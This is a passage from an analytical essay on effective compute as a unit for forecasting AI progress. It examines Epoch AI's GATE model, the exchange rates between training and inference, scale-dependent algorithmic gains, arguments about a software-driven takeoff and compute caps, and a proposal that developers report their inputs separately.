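Epoch AI bases the hardware term, H, on Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 and could perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, or about 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar. Research raises both H and the software term, S. Better hardware helps only with new purchases, whereas better software immediately improves every chip already in use. Apart from this difference in timing, doubling S has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, for every task and at every scale, so this is again the form G(AC).

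The simulation adds each year's training compute to the largest training run so far. Epoch AI notes that pretraining, synthetic data, RL from human feedback and other stages now follow one another almost continuously, and uses this to justify modeling training as one steady process. That is reasonable for the timing of training, but it is no reason to think that an effective FLOP has the same value in each stage.

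GATE also includes inference compute. Extra inference can make a model capable of harder tasks, as if its training run had been larger:

C_total = C_T × ι^(1/m).

C_T is effective training compute, ι is the factor by which inference compute increases, and m is the number of tenfold increases in inference that replace one tenfold increase in training. Epoch AI takes m to be between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a training run of 10^30 effective FLOP combined with 100 times as much inference counts as 10^31 effective FLOP. This exchange holds for only a few orders of magnitude, so inference cannot fully replace training.

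Within those limits, the formula assumes that training and inference are separable, so using 100 times as much inference multiplies every model's effective compute by the same factor. If METR's December 2026 hypothesis is right and models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, m would have to vary from model to model.

The same S also applies to training and inference, which some evidence supports. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares estimates of algorithmic progress in each. The price of a fixed level of capability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. Those declines also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and developers' use of extra training to make models cheaper to run. After an adjustment for hardware, the algorithmic part is close to the rate for pretraining. The average rates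 thus support a common S, but the hundredfold spread across benchmarks and levels makes it hard to put a single price on capability.

The exchange rate between training and inference is less certain than the formula suggests. *GATE* and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* both cite a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson but give different rates. In *GATE*, one order of magnitude of training replaces one to two of inference. In the later paper, one to two orders of magnitude of training replace one of inference. The two ranges overlap only at one for one. At their far ends, 100 times more inference is worth a 10-fold increase in training under *GATE*'s range and a 10,000-fold increase under the later paper's, if the exchange can extend that far.

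The framework's main limitation, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension, misses how improvements vary with scale, and leaves out the availability and quality of data. Users of the online version can change the growth rates and the cost of research, but not the assumption that the result is one stock of effective compute.

### Models that separate the inputs

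Several models from 2026 keep some inputs separate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a simpler model by adding data, compute for experiments and compute for inference. Data helps produce AI capabilities, while the two kinds of compute help find better algorithms. Any of these inputs can become a bottleneck if the others are poor substitutes for it. For example, ten times as many AI researchers would find fewer than ten times as many improvements if they had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas.

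This structure lets forecasters ask what happens when one input stops growing. The answer depends on how easily inputs can replace one another, which is fixed in advance in a model with a single stock of effective compute. The paper also cites an argument that most algorithmic progress gets more out of the same data. If so, that progress would count as a multiplier on data instead of on compute, and data might not become a bottleneck.

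*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates efficiency, the falling cost of a fixed task, separately from capability, the growing range of tasks that AI can do. In the usual effective-compute model, as today's tasks get cheaper, harder tasks automatically come within reach at the same rate. Separate estimates allow for the possibility that developers get much better at making an existing kind of model cheaply while progressing more slowly on new abilities.

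A debate about Anthropic shows how much separate inputs can matter to a conclusion. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in the company's AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45,

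where labor includes work by both people and AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a reason to buy more compute so that they can test more ideas. Suppose that labor and compute both quadruple. Progress becomes four times as fast, but labor without extra compute would have made it only 2.1 times as fast. An observer who counted only AI labor would give it credit for the whole increase.

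This formula is itself an index with fixed weights, which could be wrong, though Tadepalli argues that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact equation. The formula's advantage is that readers can see the compute term and change it. Tadepalli concludes that the larger role for compute also changes the policy implication, favoring rules that restrict R&D compute.

Other recent models still pool most of the inputs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a developer that divides compute among serving customers, safety and capability research. At full speed, half the compute goes to capability research and 5% to safety. AI then takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Pretraining, RL and experiments all count as capability research. This simplification matters little for the model's main question, which is how the growth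 of installed compute affects the verification of agreements. It would matter more if an agreement restricted only one kind of training.

### A gain measured at another scale

Suppose that a new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 100 in frontier runs, and that the gain grows as C^0.2, where C is the compute of the run that uses the recipe. At a thousandth of that compute, the gain is

100 × (1/1,000)^0.2 ≈ 25.

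A forecaster who applies the frontier figure to a small developer would overstate that developer's effective compute fourfold. For example, if the frontier run used 10^27 FLOP, a small developer's run of 10^24 FLOP would have an effective compute of 2.5 × 10^25, but the forecaster would estimate 10^26. Applying the small developer's figure to frontier runs would understate their effective compute.

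The same example shows why it is hard to divide past progress between compute and algorithms. Moving from the old recipe at the smaller budget to the new recipe at the larger one raises effective compute, measured with the old recipe, 100,000-fold. If the developer changes the recipe first, algorithms contribute a factor of 25 and the larger budget contributes 4,000. If the developer raises the budget first, the budget contributes 1,000 and algorithms contribute 100. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms' share is 28% in the first case and 40% in the second.

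Forecasts often estimate the share of AI progress that comes from algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* puts it at perhaps 60% or 80%, and attributes the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. From this it argues that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by only 15% or 20%, partly because engineering is only one of the inputs to better algorithms. The general argument holds for any share below 100%, but the exact share has no unique value if the algorithms help more at larger scales.

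### Scale dependence and a software-driven takeoff

Some forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development even if nobody builds more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines a software-driven intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress through software advances alone, compressing years of progress into months or less. Software here includes data, algorithms, code, the way companies organize research, and entirely new approaches to AI. The speed of such an explosion depends on how much these advances can achieve with a fixed amount of hardware, which historical trends in effective compute do not measure directly.

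Drawing on work by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that algorithms improved efficiency about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The corresponding doubling times are about 7 and 13 months. Most of the improvement at 10^18 FLOP came from the one-time switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so progress from the other changes at that scale was much slower still.

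This is an argument against a rapid software-driven takeoff. If algorithms improved slowly at constant compute in the past, they may improve slowly again when the supply of chips is fixed. Larger runs also make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. A researcher testing a new method at 10^18 FLOP might see a gain too small to distinguish from better tuning, while the same method at 10^24 FLOP would clearly beat the old one. If compute were held constant, researchers would lose this help in discovering better methods.

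Forethought also presents an argument in the other direction, that learning past progress depended on scale might reasonably make someone more confident in a later takeoff. If different algorithms become useful at different scales, the past is a weaker guide to the future, because developers may find only a few important improvements at one scale and many at another. A takeoff that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP could draw on methods that nobody could have recognized at 10^27.

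The first argument has more evidence, although the large historical gain is extrapolated from small experiments. Forethought supports the second mainly with analogies. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do things that no other primate can. Similarly, organizing 10,000 people well probably brings more benefits than organizing ten. These analogies suggest that a rich supply of new algorithms is possible, but they don't show that the next few orders of magnitude will contain such a supply. A forecaster who accepts both arguments should lower the central estimate of software progress at constant compute and widen the range around it.

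Much also depends on RL for reasoning, which has no comparable measurement. Forethought thinks the benefits of RL probably grow strongly with scale, since a model has to solve some problems before RL can reinforce its successes, and small models often level off early. But a proper test would have to measure how much RL improves performance on unfamiliar tasks, and there is no agreed way to do that.

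These findings also matter for proposals to limit AI development. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The agreement's drafters also wanted to restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If much of that decline depended on larger runs, the cap would hold back progress for longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

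AI 2040, a plan to scale training runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress, faces the opposite problem. Larger runs would make new algorithmic improvements both more valuable and easier to find. Forethought compares slowing progress under these conditions to trying to keep the Transformer undiscovered in 2026, when even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM. It regards this scale dependence as moderate evidence that such a plan would fail.

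### When a new paradigm changes the unit

A new approach to AI could make effective compute almost useless as a unit. For example, doubling compute under the new approach might improve capability as much as a 1,000-fold increase does with today's recipe. Ten doublings would raise physical compute about 1,000-fold. Effective compute would rise 10^30-fold if today's recipe is the reference, and about 1,000-fold if the new one is.

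Both numbers are correct, but a forecast based on the old unit would be a poor guide to what happens next. A threshold that seemed decades away, such as a further 10^12-fold increase in effective compute, would be only four doublings away. A forecaster using the new unit might see a modest increase in efficiency and miss an enormous change in capability. If the new approach could do things that the old recipe could not do with any amount of compute, its effective compute would be undefined in the old unit.

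The switch to reasoning training may have been a mild version of this, at least for mathematics and coding. Forecasters can choose a newer reference recipe, but they then have to convert their old thresholds to the new unit, which requires measurements of both recipes at similar levels of capability.

### One number or several

The main defense of effective compute is that forecasters need a model simple enough to use. Epoch AI argues in *GATE* that few factors can predict AI progress at scale as well as software-adjusted compute. More detailed models need estimates of how every pair of inputs interacts, and most of those estimates don't exist. If the modeler has to guess them, the extra detail may only hide the uncertainty.

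An error in the index may also be small compared with other errors in a forecast. If the index is wrong by a factor k and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the forecast date moves by

ln k/ln g years.

At the earlier growth rate of 12-fold a year, using 5.6 instead of 8.3 for the shift toward RL moves the forecast date by about two months. A fourfold error from measuring a gain at the wrong scale moves it by seven months. Forecasters are often uncertain by several orders of magnitude about how much effective compute a capability requires, so improving the index might not be the best use of their time.

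That defense is weaker when growth is slow. If compute stops growing and effective compute grows only threefold a year, the same fourfold error moves the date by 15 months. Confusing the 21,400-fold historical gain with the 155-fold gain at constant compute would move it by more than four years. People most want the forecasts for a software-driven takeoff or a cap on compute, where these conditions hold. Some conclusions do not depend on the index. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the research behind the report, Davidson gives high-level takeaways meant to hold even for readers who reject the framework.

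The alternative is for developers to report the inputs separately and leave forecasters to combine them. Anthropic has moved partway in this direction by reporting compute allocation alongside measures of AI-led research and human oversight. As Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, notes, the company considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. For forecasts of capability, the following figures would be more useful than a single total:

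| Figure | What a forecaster could do with it |
|---|---|
| Parameters, training tokens and unique tokens | Correct for over-training and repeated data |
| Pretraining compute and RL compute for each model | Calculate how the mix has changed |
| A new recipe's gain at two or more budgets | Check whether the gain depends on scale |
| Scores at several limits on output tokens | Separate the effects of training and inference |

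Companies have commercial reasons to keep most of these figures secret, but a regulator or outside auditor could receive them in confidence and publish only the shares and gains. Forecasters would still have to choose how to combine the inputs, so two of them could reach different results from the same data. Readers could then see which choice caused the disagreement.

A forecaster without such data can keep the single number and run the model twice, once with a constant algorithmic gain and once with a gain that grows with compute. If the two predicted dates are close, the simplification has little effect on the forecast. If they are years apart, the forecast should give both.
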